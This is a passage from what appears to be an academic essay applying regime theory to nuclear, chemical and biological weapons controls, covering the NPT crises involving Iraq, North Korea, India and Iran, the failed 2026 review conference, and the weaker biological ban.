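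The survey evidence does not refute Tannenwald, whose evidence is mainly about officials. A norm can be strong among the few hundred people who plan and order nuclear attacks even if most citizens have never thought about it. Diplomats' immunity from arrest works in much the same way. But if the norm depends on a small group, it may be less secure than one the public shares, because a new leader can quickly replace many of the group's members.

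Surveys of individuals also don't measure the converging expectations among states that make a regime. A survey can show whether Americans approve of a strike on Iran, but a regime would depend on whether officials in Washington, Moscow and Beijing expect restraint from one another and think they owe it to one another. Researchers have very little evidence of these beliefs from any country except the United States.

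### Is non-use a regime?

Krasner allows all four parts of a regime to be implicit, so the non-use of nuclear weapons could count as a regime even without a treaty. It has a plausible principle, the belief that even small nuclear weapons differ in kind from other weapons. It also has a norm against using them first. Governments state both fairly often. In November 2022, after Russia had made nuclear threats over Ukraine, Russia and the other G20 members accepted a summit declaration that called the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible".

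The rules on using nuclear weapons have gaps. In 1995 the five nuclear-weapon states each promised not to use nuclear weapons against NPT members without them, but all but China made an exception for states that attack in alliance with a nuclear-armed state. The following year, the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to the law of war. It could not decide whether this would hold in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake, which is a case several nuclear-armed states plan for.

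The largest gap is the lack of decision-making procedures. Each nuclear-armed state decides alone whether to use its weapons, and no body has the task of judging whether a use was justified. Almost every norm in world politics would meet this part of Krasner's definition if any reaction by other governments, such as consulting allies or condemning threats at the UN, counted as an implicit procedure.

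Non-use of nuclear weapons is therefore better described as a norm than as a regime, and the surveys don't establish how much of it comes from taboo and how much from prudence. If leaders hold back mainly because they fear setting a precedent, a single use that ended a war quickly and brought no retaliation could weaken restraint everywhere. Restraint based on a belief that nuclear use is wrong would be more likely to survive, much as the norm against chemical weapons has outlasted several violations.

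## Observed crises: is the nonproliferation regime weakening or ending?

Breaches reveal more about a rule than compliance does, because a state that complies seldom has to say why, while a violator has to decide whether to hide the breach, excuse it or deny that the rule applies. Kratochwil and Ruggie therefore judged a norm by the excuses governments offer and by how others receive them. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by appealing to an exception. A state that openly rejects a rule challenges it more seriously than one that excuses a breach.

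If other governments respond to a violation by punishing the violator or tightening the rules, they probably still expect one another to comply. The rule is weakening if they condemn violations by rivals but excuse those by friends, even if they all still endorse it publicly. Punishment is not conclusive evidence, though, since governments sometimes punish a violation mainly because they dislike the state responsible.

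By Krasner's tests, new rules or procedures are a change within a regime, while new principles or norms are a change of the regime itself. A regime is weakening when conduct departs further and further from its rules.

### Iraq and the stronger inspections

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted IAEA inspections. In the 1980s, inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. During the same period, Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at the centre. The inspectors concentrated on what Iraq had declared and did not look in those buildings. They uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council gave them much wider powers.

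Iraq had hidden its nuclear weapons programme and never claimed a right to it. Other states responded by strengthening inspections. In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement under which a state reports many more of its nuclear activities and gives inspectors access to more places at short notice. More than 140 states have brought it into force.

This was a change within the regime that strengthened it. The norm against acquiring nuclear weapons stayed the same, while the rules for checking compliance became stricter. But the protocol is voluntary, and Brazil has refused to accept further restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states make progress on disarmament. The dispute over Article VI therefore already limits how far members can improve inspections.

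### North Korea's withdrawal

In less than twenty years, North Korea moved from making excuses for its conduct to rejecting the nonproliferation rules. When it announced its withdrawal from the Nonproliferation Treaty in January 2003, it gave one day's notice instead of three months. It claimed to have served the rest of the period in 1993, when it announced a withdrawal and suspended it a day before it was due to take effect. It blamed American hostility and said it had no intention of making nuclear weapons. By 2005 it said it had them, in 2006 it tested one, and in 2022 it passed a law that its leader said made its nuclear status irreversible.

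At first, the response supported the norm. The Security Council unanimously imposed sanctions after the 2006 test and demanded that North Korea return to the treaty. Russia and China voted for several more rounds of sanctions, and no other state has withdrawn from the treaty.

The great powers have since stopped agreeing on North Korea. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that monitored the sanctions. According to the Arms Control Association, the president of the 2026 review conference dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons from the draft, apparently because Russia objected. Russia has relied on North Korean shells and soldiers in its war against Ukraine, so its position may reflect gratitude more than a new view of proliferation.

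"Weakening" describes the nonproliferation regime better than "ending." The remaining members did not give up the norm against proliferation, but they failed to stop one state from leaving with technology it had developed as a member. Some of them now treat the result as normal.

### The exemption for India

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2008 exemption for India is harder to label because nobody broke a rule. The suppliers changed their own guidelines by consensus, which looks like a change within the regime. India promised to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspectors and continue its pause in nuclear testing. Supporters argued that this brought a large nuclear country closer to the rules than it had been in decades.

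But the exemption conflicted with a promise NPT members made when they extended the treaty in 1995. They agreed that new nuclear supplies should go only to states that accepted inspections of all their nuclear activities and made a binding commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons. India had done neither. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted the exemption but gave way under heavy American pressure. China later built more reactors in Pakistan, which had no exemption, arguing that an older contract covered them.

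The exemption for India therefore weakened the regime. The suppliers kept the general rule but made an exception for a country that the United States wanted as a partner. Another state considering its nuclear options could conclude that a large enough market may eventually win it an exemption too. The exemption was not a change of regime, because the suppliers did not recognise India as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty or offer the same terms to everyone.

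### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Its supporters had not broken the NPT, and they described the ban as a way to carry out Article VI. The United States, Britain and France replied that they would never join.

The ban treaty attempts to change the regime because it introduces a new norm, not just a new procedure. The NPT lets the five nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals while they negotiate, whereas the ban makes possession unlawful for every member. The attempt has not succeeded, since no nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined and expectations about possession have not converged. It has also not done the damage that some critics feared, because its members have stayed in the NPT and still accept inspections.

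### Iran's dispute with the inspectors

Iran has stayed in the treaty and denies any breach, but it has kept inspectors out of its most important nuclear sites since June 2025. Its dispute with the IAEA began in 2002, when an exiled opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. Iran said it was exercising its right to peaceful nuclear technology. Under the 2015 agreement, it accepted strict limits on enrichment. The United States left that agreement in 2018, although inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began exceeding them the following year and stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021.

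Inspectors had also found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board ruled that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. According to the UK government (2026), the reason was Iran's failure to deal credibly with concerns more than six years old. Reuters' *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) notes that Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the day after the ruling. The United States joined the bombing later that month.

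The timing also kept inspectors from visiting another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran had declared the plant on 12 June, and inspectors had planned to go there on the 13th, Reuters reported in November 2026. The agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. What happened to the uranium remains unclear. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) puts Iran's stock at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but they have been unable to verify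 it since the bombing.

Diplomacy was little more successful. In September 2025, Britain, France and Germany restored the UN sanctions that the 2015 agreement had lifted, using a procedure that could not be vetoed. Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia had voted to keep the sanctions lifted, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A US-Iranian memorandum in June promised an end to the war, and the IAEA expected inspections to resume, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). An Iranian diplomat quickly said that inspections would come only after a final deal, according to Yamaguchi and Gambrell's *Iranian diplomat says nuclear site inspections will only come after final deal* (2026).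 On 8 July, Trump declared the ceasefire void and American strikes resumed, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik.

The Board had a duty to report the 2025 finding to the Security Council, but twice put this off to give Iran more time. It reported the finding on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that China, Russia and Niger voted against, and that new sanctions are unlikely because China and Russia can veto them. Both countries voted in favour when the Board last reported Iran, in February 2006. The great powers no longer agree on how to respond to the same country, which is a more worrying sign for the regime than Iran's own conduct. But the change in China's and Russia's position may reflect the bombing of Iran since 2006 rather than less concern about proliferation.

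### Iran's excuses and its place in the treaty

Iran mostly excuses its conduct rather than rejecting the rules. After the September vote, its foreign ministry denied any non-compliance and blamed the American and Israeli attacks for the loss of access (Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026)). The Associated Press reports that Iran also told the IAEA of its "firm commitment" to resume full safeguards when legal and practical conditions allow. In late November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, added a more political condition, that the IAEA must first condemn the attacks. According to Rahman (2026), in *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, Eslami also described the suspension as a wartime security measure unrelated to secrecy.

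Part of this excuse is reasonable. Coe and Vaynman's argument that inspections can expose a state to attack applies directly to Iran, whose enemies have bombed its nuclear sites and threaten to do so again. Iran has complained to the IAEA about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and has asked for assurances that others will not exploit what inspectors learn. But the excuse does not cover the earlier breach, because the Board made its finding before the bombing began, and the undeclared uranium was already years old. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)).

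Iran is still a member of the NPT. On 23 November its foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said it had not decided to leave, according to Sputnik. In September Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, had said the decision would depend on American behaviour, and that Iran still followed Khamenei's religious ruling against nuclear weapons (Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026)). He has since said Iran might leave if the attacks resume. The head of parliament's national security committee said parliament would quickly pass an exit law once the leadership decided to leave (Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026)).

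These statements use membership as a bargaining chip. They also suggest that Iran's leaders think leaving would harm them, perhaps through the loss of Russian and Chinese support or another round of bombing. For now, Iran is a case of weakening, because practice falls far short of the safeguards rules but neither Iran nor its critics have renounced the norm.

### Does force enforce the regime or replace it?

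States often have to enforce international rules themselves because they have no common police force. The American and Israeli governments justified the strikes as a way to keep Iran from getting a bomb, and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons is the nonproliferation regime's central aim. On this view, a rule that nobody will enforce is worth little, and the Board's six years of patience had only given Iran time to enrich more uranium.

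Self-help can be part of a regime if the members have agreed when to use it. Under world trade rules, a country may retaliate against illegal tariffs only after a panel has ruled in its favour and the members have authorised it. The nuclear rules leave that decision to the Security Council. The Board had found a breach one day before the first strikes but had not yet reported it to the Council, which never authorised force. Israel is also not a member of the treaty and has nuclear weapons.

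Reactions to attacks on safeguarded nuclear sites have changed considerably since June 1981, when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which was under IAEA safeguards. The Security Council unanimously condemned that attack, with the United States voting in favour, and called it a serious threat to the safeguards system. In 2025 the United States took part in an attack on safeguarded sites. Such attacks can also backfire. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the Osirak bombing led Iraq to replace a loosely organised effort with a determined secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered a decade later.

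The strikes on Iran did much more physical damage than the attack on Osirak and may have delayed an Iranian bomb by years. In Keohane's functional theory, regimes are supposed to give states reliable information about what other states are doing, and the strikes also destroyed much of that information about Iran. Before June 2025, inspectors could say how much highly enriched uranium Iran had. In November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained to the IAEA Board that the agency had lost track of it for a year and a half.

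Other governments may also conclude that nuclear weapons protect a state better than treaty membership does. North Korea left the treaty, built nuclear weapons and has not had its nuclear sites attacked, while Iran stayed in the treaty, has no bomb and has had its sites attacked several times. The comparison is unfair in some ways, since North Korea could already devastate Seoul with artillery, but a government that fears attack may give little weight to the differences.

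In this case, the attackers used force in place of the regime's procedures while appealing to its central principle. If other states came to accept such strikes as the normal response to a suspected programme, that would be a change of regime. The working norm would shift from forbidding members without nuclear weapons to acquire them to forbidding states to acquire them only when a stronger state objects and is willing to bomb. Most governments have not accepted this, and the IAEA still reports to all its members, so the older regime survives alongside the use of force.

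### The review conference of 2026

The treaty's members tried to agree on how to judge Iran at the review conference that ended on 22 May. The final draft contained one paragraph in square brackets, which mark text that has not been agreed. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) quotes the paragraph, which expressed serious concern about unresolved safeguards breaches and ended by stating that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the draft had dropped earlier wording that condemned the attacks on its nuclear facilities.

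The clause contained very little that was new. Iran had already promised in Article II not to acquire nuclear weapons, and its leaders were still citing a religious ruling against them. The two sides were arguing about whether the members should single out one violator while leaving out the states that had bombed it. That is somewhat reassuring about the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons, but members that cannot agree on who has broken the regime's rules are poorly placed to enforce them.

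The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, did not put the draft to a decision, so nobody had to block it publicly. The American delegate nevertheless accused Iran of holding the members hostage and said they may have witnessed "the end of the relevancy of the Review Conference process", according to United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The two previous conferences failed for other reasons. In 2015 the United States rejected a plan for talks on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied.

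Disputes over disarmament, as well as Iran, stood in the way of agreement in 2026. Many members without nuclear weapons wanted firm steps towards disarmament. The five nuclear-weapon states were quarrelling over one another's arsenals, but the Arms Control Association reports that they worked together to remove specific commitments from the text. By the last version, the president had dropped or weakened wording on no first use, a successor to New START and a halt to producing material for weapons. He had also cut the statement that the treaty's indefinite extension does not allow indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. An earlier plan had the five presenting reports on their arsenals for open discussion in every review cycle, but the last version kept only a private session in the next cycle. Elbahtimy observed that by the final day even many of the treaty's traditional supporters did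 not care whether the draft passed.

The members still agreed on a good deal. They expressed general support for the treaty throughout the conference, and after the talks failed, China called it the cornerstone of nonproliferation and disarmament. The last draft kept the duty to disarm under Article VI and the principle that nobody can win a nuclear war. It also kept a call for the nuclear-weapon states to ratify the test ban, because a large majority resisted American efforts to delete it. The members never adopted the draft, so it is weaker evidence of agreement than an approved text.

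### Two readings of the failures

The more hopeful reading is that a failed conference leaves the treaty untouched. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, noted afterwards that every legal commitment remained in force. NTI's *Three Strikes* (2026) compares the reviews to the annual UN climate summits, which often produce weak agreements but keep governments talking and accountable for their actions. Past conferences also give this view some support. Only four of the eleven (1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010) produced an agreed final document on the substance of the treaty. The 1990 conference failed, but the members still made the treaty permanent five years later.

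Elbahtimy rejects this as self-soothing. He argues that treaties draw their strength from political authority and members' continued investment as well as from their text, and that three failures in a row have left this treaty weaker. NTI itself accepts that confidence will erode if the bargain looks increasingly one-sided. Six months after the conference, Khotcholava still found divisions over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses (*The fault lines that persist six months on*, 2026).

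The disarmament record partly supports this gloomier view. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that Article VI requires states to bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion, not merely to hold them. American officials have disputed that reading and pointed to the large cuts since the 1980s, when the world had about 70,000 warheads. But the cuts have slowed, China is building up quickly, and no treaty has limited the largest arsenals since New START expired.

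The political scientist Kjølv Egeland, who co-wrote the 2025 study of the treaty's extension, takes the more radical view that the regime protects a nuclear hierarchy. In his view, the bargain is not failing, because the nuclear-weapon states never seriously meant to keep their side. Their promise to disarm keeps the other members patient by making the nuclear states' privilege look temporary. The five states' joint editing of the 2026 draft fits this account well, but the account is less convincing about why so many other states stay in the treaty. Those states benefit from having neighbours without nuclear weapons whether or not the five disarm, and would risk losing that benefit if the treaty collapsed, so the regime can be useful to them even if it is also a hierarchy.

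Both readings can also be right about different parts of the treaty. The norm against acquiring nuclear weapons still has almost universal support, while the expectation that the five recognized nuclear-weapon states will disarm has become much weaker. By Krasner's tests, the regime is weakening but has not ended, because its members have neither abandoned its principles nor agreed on new ones.

An Iranian withdrawal from the treaty would be the clearest test of whether the regime is weakening or ending. If Iran left and built a bomb, but its neighbours stayed in and Russia and China joined in punishing it, the regime's principles would have survived their hardest challenge. Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would follow "as soon as possible". If Saudi Arabia did so and other governments accepted both programmes, the regime would be ending.

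Such a chain of withdrawals could still come from fear of Iran and have little to do with Article VI. The departure of a state with no nuclear-armed enemy and no dispute with inspectors would be better evidence that the bargain itself had failed. If its withdrawal notice cited the nuclear-weapon states' failure to disarm, and similar notices from other states followed, the withdrawals would be hard to explain any other way.

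## Comparison: chemical weapons, biological weapons and cases with no rules

Regime theory has trouble explaining how the nuclear rules began and why states accept unequal duties under them. The reason may be that nuclear weapons are unusually destructive and few countries can build them, or it may be a flaw in the theory. A comparison with chemical and biological weapons can help show which is more likely. If states made the rules on those weapons in the way the theory predicts, nuclear weapons are probably an exception. If the theory has similar trouble explaining those rules, the theory itself is more likely at fault.

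### Equal duties in the chemical ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993, entered into force in 1997 and has 193 members. All promise never to make, keep or use chemical weapons and to destroy any they have. Unlike the NPT, which allows five states to keep nuclear weapons, the convention does not allow any group of members to keep its chemical weapons.

Members declare their weapons and relevant chemical plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends inspectors to check the declarations. The convention sorts chemicals into three lists by their danger and civilian uses. Sarin, a nerve agent with almost no civilian use, is on the first list. Each member may hold no more than one tonne of first-list chemicals in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing gas masks. Phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First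 World War, is on the third list because manufacturers use large amounts of it to make plastics.

A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site. The suspected state can't refuse, but it may cover equipment and papers unrelated to the complaint, which reduces the risk that inspectors will expose other military secrets. No member has ever demanded such an inspection, so nobody knows how well the procedure would work against a state determined to cheat.

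The destruction of declared weapons has gone much better. Eight members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it Russian or American. Both countries missed the final deadline of 2012, but Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, both under inspection. For these two states, the convention was a deep commitment in Downs and colleagues' sense. It also had a deadline and an inspectorate, which Article VI of the NPT lacks.

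The chemical convention also avoids one of the NPT's worst disputes because its members all have the same duties. Brazil can refuse stricter nuclear inspections until the nuclear-weapon states disarm, but no member of the chemical convention can complain of a similarly privileged group. However, the great powers could accept equal duties because they had little use for chemical weapons. Troops with masks and protective suits can survive a gas attack, and the United States and Russia kept nuclear weapons to deter each other. Equality may therefore be a result of the weapons' low military value more than a separate cause of the convention's success.

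The inequality of the nuclear rules has also hurt the chemical ban. Price and Tannenwald's 1996 essay *Norms and Deterrence* describes how Arab governments objected to a double standard, under which developing countries would give up chemical weapons while Western powers, and Israel with its undeclared nuclear arsenal, kept other means of mass destruction. Egypt has still not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Israel has signed but not ratified it.

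### How gas became taboo

Political scientist Richard Price, who wrote a book on the chemical weapons taboo, thinks it owes a great deal to chance. His account with Tannenwald begins with a conference at The Hague in 1899, where governments banned shells that spread asphyxiating gases. Nobody had developed such a shell, and the delegates agreed largely because they thought the ban unimportant. Germany began using lethal chlorine in 1915 and argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers to pieces.

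After the First World War, the chemical industry and military gas departments, especially in the United States and Britain, exaggerated the danger of future gas attacks. The companies wanted tariffs against foreign competitors, and the departments wanted to survive budget cuts. Instead, their campaign frightened citizens into wanting a ban. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts unanimously recommended treating gas like any other weapon, but the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on its first use. Other delegates accepted this partly because they thought they were only repeating the ban of 1899. The Washington treaty never took effect, but negotiators used its clause on gas as the basis for the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which still bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war.

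*Poison Weapons Taboo*, an article on the rival explanations, recounts Michael Mandelbaum's suggestion that the taboo comes from an aversion to toxic substances, which humans inherited because it helped their ancestors survive. Price rejects this. An inherited aversion would also have been just as strong in 1915, yet several armies adopted gas within months.

The Second World War is the main evidence that the taboo affected conduct. The United States did not use gas against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels on Pacific islands, even though Price and Tannenwald think it would have been enormously effective there and carried no threat of retaliation. Historians usually attribute the general absence of gas warfare to fear of retaliation, revulsion together with the Geneva Protocol, and armies' lack of preparation. Price and Tannenwald reply that armies were unprepared partly because of the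 revulsion. This is plausible, but it makes their argument harder to test, because they can attribute even practical reasons for restraint to the norm.

Hegemonic stability theory explains this history poorly. The United States already had the world's largest economy in 1925, when it signed the Geneva Protocol, but it did not ratify the protocol until 1975. The norm became established during those fifty years without the leading power's formal consent. Price and Tannenwald also argue that regime theories built on rational self-interest explain little about where such norms come from, because these theories take states' interests as given.

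The functional theory fits the 1993 convention much better. The convention's members already disapproved of gas, and they created an organisation to give them information about one another's stocks and factories. The theory's difficulty with origins therefore does not seem unique to nuclear weapons.

### Violations in Syria and elsewhere

Iraq used gas extensively in its war with Iran in the 1980s and did not admit it until the war's last year. Price said in an interview for BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement* that Iraq's denials helped mark such weapons as aberrant even while it was using them. By Kratochwil and Ruggie's standard, though, other governments' reaction also matters, and it was weak. Many governments preferred Iraq to Iran and did very little to punish Iraq.

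In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Under threat of American strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. That autumn, *Taboo or Not Taboo* (Price 2013) argued that the attack was reinforcing the taboo against chemical weapons, because it had caused a wide outcry and both sides in the war denied using them.

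Syria had kept part of its programme, however, and investigators found that its forces used chlorine repeatedly and sarin again in 2017. Russia responded by using its Security Council veto to end their joint UN–OPCW inquiry. In June 2018 the convention's members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself identify those responsible for attacks in Syria, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. NPT members could hardly have taken either step, because they decide by consensus.

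Russia has also been accused of using chemical weapons. Britain blamed it for a nerve agent attack on a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018, and the United States said in 2024 that Russian troops had used the choking agent chloropicrin in Ukraine. The OPCW has found riot-control gas, which the convention bans as a method of warfare, in samples from the Ukrainian front, but has not said who used it. Russia denies all of this. In 2023 OPCW members voted it off the executive council for the first time.

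The accused governments still deny using chemical weapons rather than defending their use, so the norm has survived. But the convention failed to protect people in Syria for years, and its members could not force a state with a great-power ally to stop. Price correctly predicted how governments would talk about chemical weapons but was probably too hopeful about how they would act.

### A biological ban without inspectors

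The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It now binds 189 states (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). Members may not develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. All members have the same duties, as in the chemical convention, but they created no inspectorate. They are supposed to exchange information about their laboratories once a year, but many send nothing. A member that suspects a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where five states have vetoes.

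President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before the convention existed. He did so partly because nuclear weapons made the programme unnecessary and partly because biological weapons might give poorer countries a cheap way to threaten American cities. American restraint afterwards is therefore weak evidence for the convention's influence.

The Soviet Union joined the convention and then greatly expanded its programme. From the 1970s a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat employed thousands of scientists and technicians, some of whom worked on turning plague and smallpox into weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military cause only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat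 who moved to the United States, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement.

If Alibek is right, the two governments' expectations had not converged, although both had signed the same text. Inspections might have shown Soviet officials that the American programme had ended. Inspections might not have stopped the Soviet programme, since officials may have had other reasons for it, but they would have made it much harder to justify as a response to American cheating.

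From 1995 to 2001, members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The first objection has some force. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the current talks, told Sputnik Brasil that someone could make a biological weapon in a brewery or a cheese factory (*Embaixador brasileiro diz que consenso global é crucial para salvar Convenção de Armas Biológicas*, 2026). A country may have thousands of such places, and a cheat could clean one before inspectors arrived.

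### The Geneva talks in late 2026

The convention's members returned to the subject in 2022 and set up a working group to recommend improvements. Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* reports that they planned 60 days of meetings, ten of them on compliance and verification. That year Russia also took its accusation that the United States was running military biological programmes in Ukraine to the Security Council, where only China voted with it. SIPRI's 2024 yearbook described Russia's continuing allegations as part of a campaign to undermine the international institutions against biological weapons.

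Richard Guthrie, who has long written daily reports on the convention's meetings, covered the August 2026 session in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026). The group decides by consensus. Most delegations broadly supported the draft report, but Iran and Russia had objected at recent sessions. The United States raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding" in the passage on verification, and India wanted any verification to apply equally to all members. A year earlier, President Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead international efforts to monitor biological weapons, as the Indian newspaper Metro Vaartha reported. The American hesitation was therefore about the form of monitoring at least as much as the principle.

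By the end of that session, delegates had agreed to 93.5% of the draft at least informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But members can still abandon every agreed paragraph if they can't agree on the whole. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that members remained deeply divided over export controls. Some wanted easier access to biological technology for peaceful purposes, while others insisted on their right to refuse sales that might contribute to weapons. The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the whole process could implode if the talks failed.

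The final five-day session opened on 7 December. The members hope to send recommendations to a review conference in 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. In a message to the meeting, António Guterres pointed out that the convention still has no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Even full agreement would not bring inspectors soon, because the draft proposes another working group to discuss verification.

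### Can a norm without verification be a regime?

The biological ban has a clear principle and a norm that no government openly rejects. It has fewer rules than the chemical ban because its members have not agreed on lists of permitted quantities, and its procedures depend heavily on the Security Council. On paper, it therefore only just meets Krasner's four-part definition, which does not include verification.

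The case for calling the Biological Weapons Convention a regime is weaker if one takes the words "around which actor expectations converge" seriously. Members can be fairly confident that others will condemn biological weapons in public, but they have much less reason to be confident about what happens in one another's laboratories. The Soviet programme shows how far a member's conduct can depart from its public position. The convention is probably best described as a weak regime, with a strong norm and very little institutional machinery.

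Guthrie defends the Biological Weapons Convention by arguing that biological weapons have not become as widespread as many people feared, and he gives the convention a major share of the credit. It may deserve some, because a government that wants such weapons has to hide them from its own scientists and allies as well as its enemies. But armies also have practical reasons to avoid weapons that act slowly and might infect their own troops, so much of the restraint might have occurred without the convention.

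### Areas where states made no rules

All three of these bans are cases in which states made rules, which limits what we can learn from them. In *International Nonregimes*, Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues (2007) complained that research on regimes had almost no control groups, because scholars studied successful negotiations and ignored areas in which states had made no rules.

Scholars who study only problems for which states agreed on a treaty may overestimate the importance of networks of experts. If experts campaigned on nine out of ten of these problems, but also on nine out of ten problems for which states agreed on nothing, their presence does not distinguish success from failure. Adler's explanation of the treaty on missile defence faces this difficulty. Dimitrov and colleagues note that experts have been just as active on coral reefs, which have no treaty.

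They define a nonregime as a public policy area without multilateral agreements to coordinate what states do. A treaty that fails is still a regime by this definition, so they count biological weapons as an area with a regime. To avoid an endless list of trivial cases, such as street litter, they include only problems where states could gain from cooperating and where at least one other condition favours a regime, such as pressure from campaigners or support from the leading power. States have never begun serious talks on some of these problems, while on others the talks have stalled or governments have given up.

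Tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges than the missiles the superpowers aimed at each other's territory, are one of the two arms control cases. In September 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw or destroy many of these weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar steps. Neither government declared how many it had, accepted inspections or took on a legal obligation. States without nuclear weapons began pressing for firmer controls in 1998, but they had little to bargain with. Their most serious threat would have been to leave the NPT, but leaving would have undermined the cause they were promoting.

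The other case is small arms, from pistols to portable anti-aircraft missiles. These were the only weapons used in 46 of the 49 regional conflicts recorded between 1990 and 2000. In the mid-1990s a network of experts helped put them on the UN's agenda, but exporters did not want to lose sales, and several governments used arms transfers in their foreign policy. In 2001 states limited the subject to illegal trade and adopted a legally non-binding programme of action. Dimitrov and colleagues point out that this leaves a large gap, because many illegal weapons begin as legal exports.

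Small arms, which Dimitrov and colleagues classify as a nonregime, are better described today as an area with weak rules. States agreed in 2001 on a binding UN protocol against trafficking in firearms, and the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 regulates exports of small arms among other weapons. Dimitrov and colleagues also treat long-range nuclear weapons as having a regime, although their definition calls for multilateral agreements and the treaties limiting these weapons had only two parties.

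### The cases side by side

The table compares the three bans with these two cases. The ratings are rough, and some would have been different thirty years ago.

| | Nuclear weapons (NPT) | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Tactical nuclear weapons | Small arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | Unequal | Equal | Equal | No treaty duties | Equal on paper, but many exporters and buyers stay out |
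| Verifiability | Fairly good for nuclear material | Good for stockpiles and large plants, poor for small amounts | Poor | Poor | Very poor |
| Military value | Very high | Low against protected troops | Low and unpredictable | High, especially for Russia | High in almost every war |
| Civilian use of the technology | Power and medicine | Wide in industry, but tiny for nerve agents | Very wide | Same as for other nuclear weapons | Policing, hunting and sport |
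| Capable actors | Nine armed states; others could build weapons | Most industrial states and a few armed groups | Many states and possibly some groups | Mainly the United States and Russia | Nearly all states and many armed groups |
| Rules in 2026 | A working regime that is weakening | A working regime with serious breaches | A strong norm with little machinery | No treaty | Weak rules |

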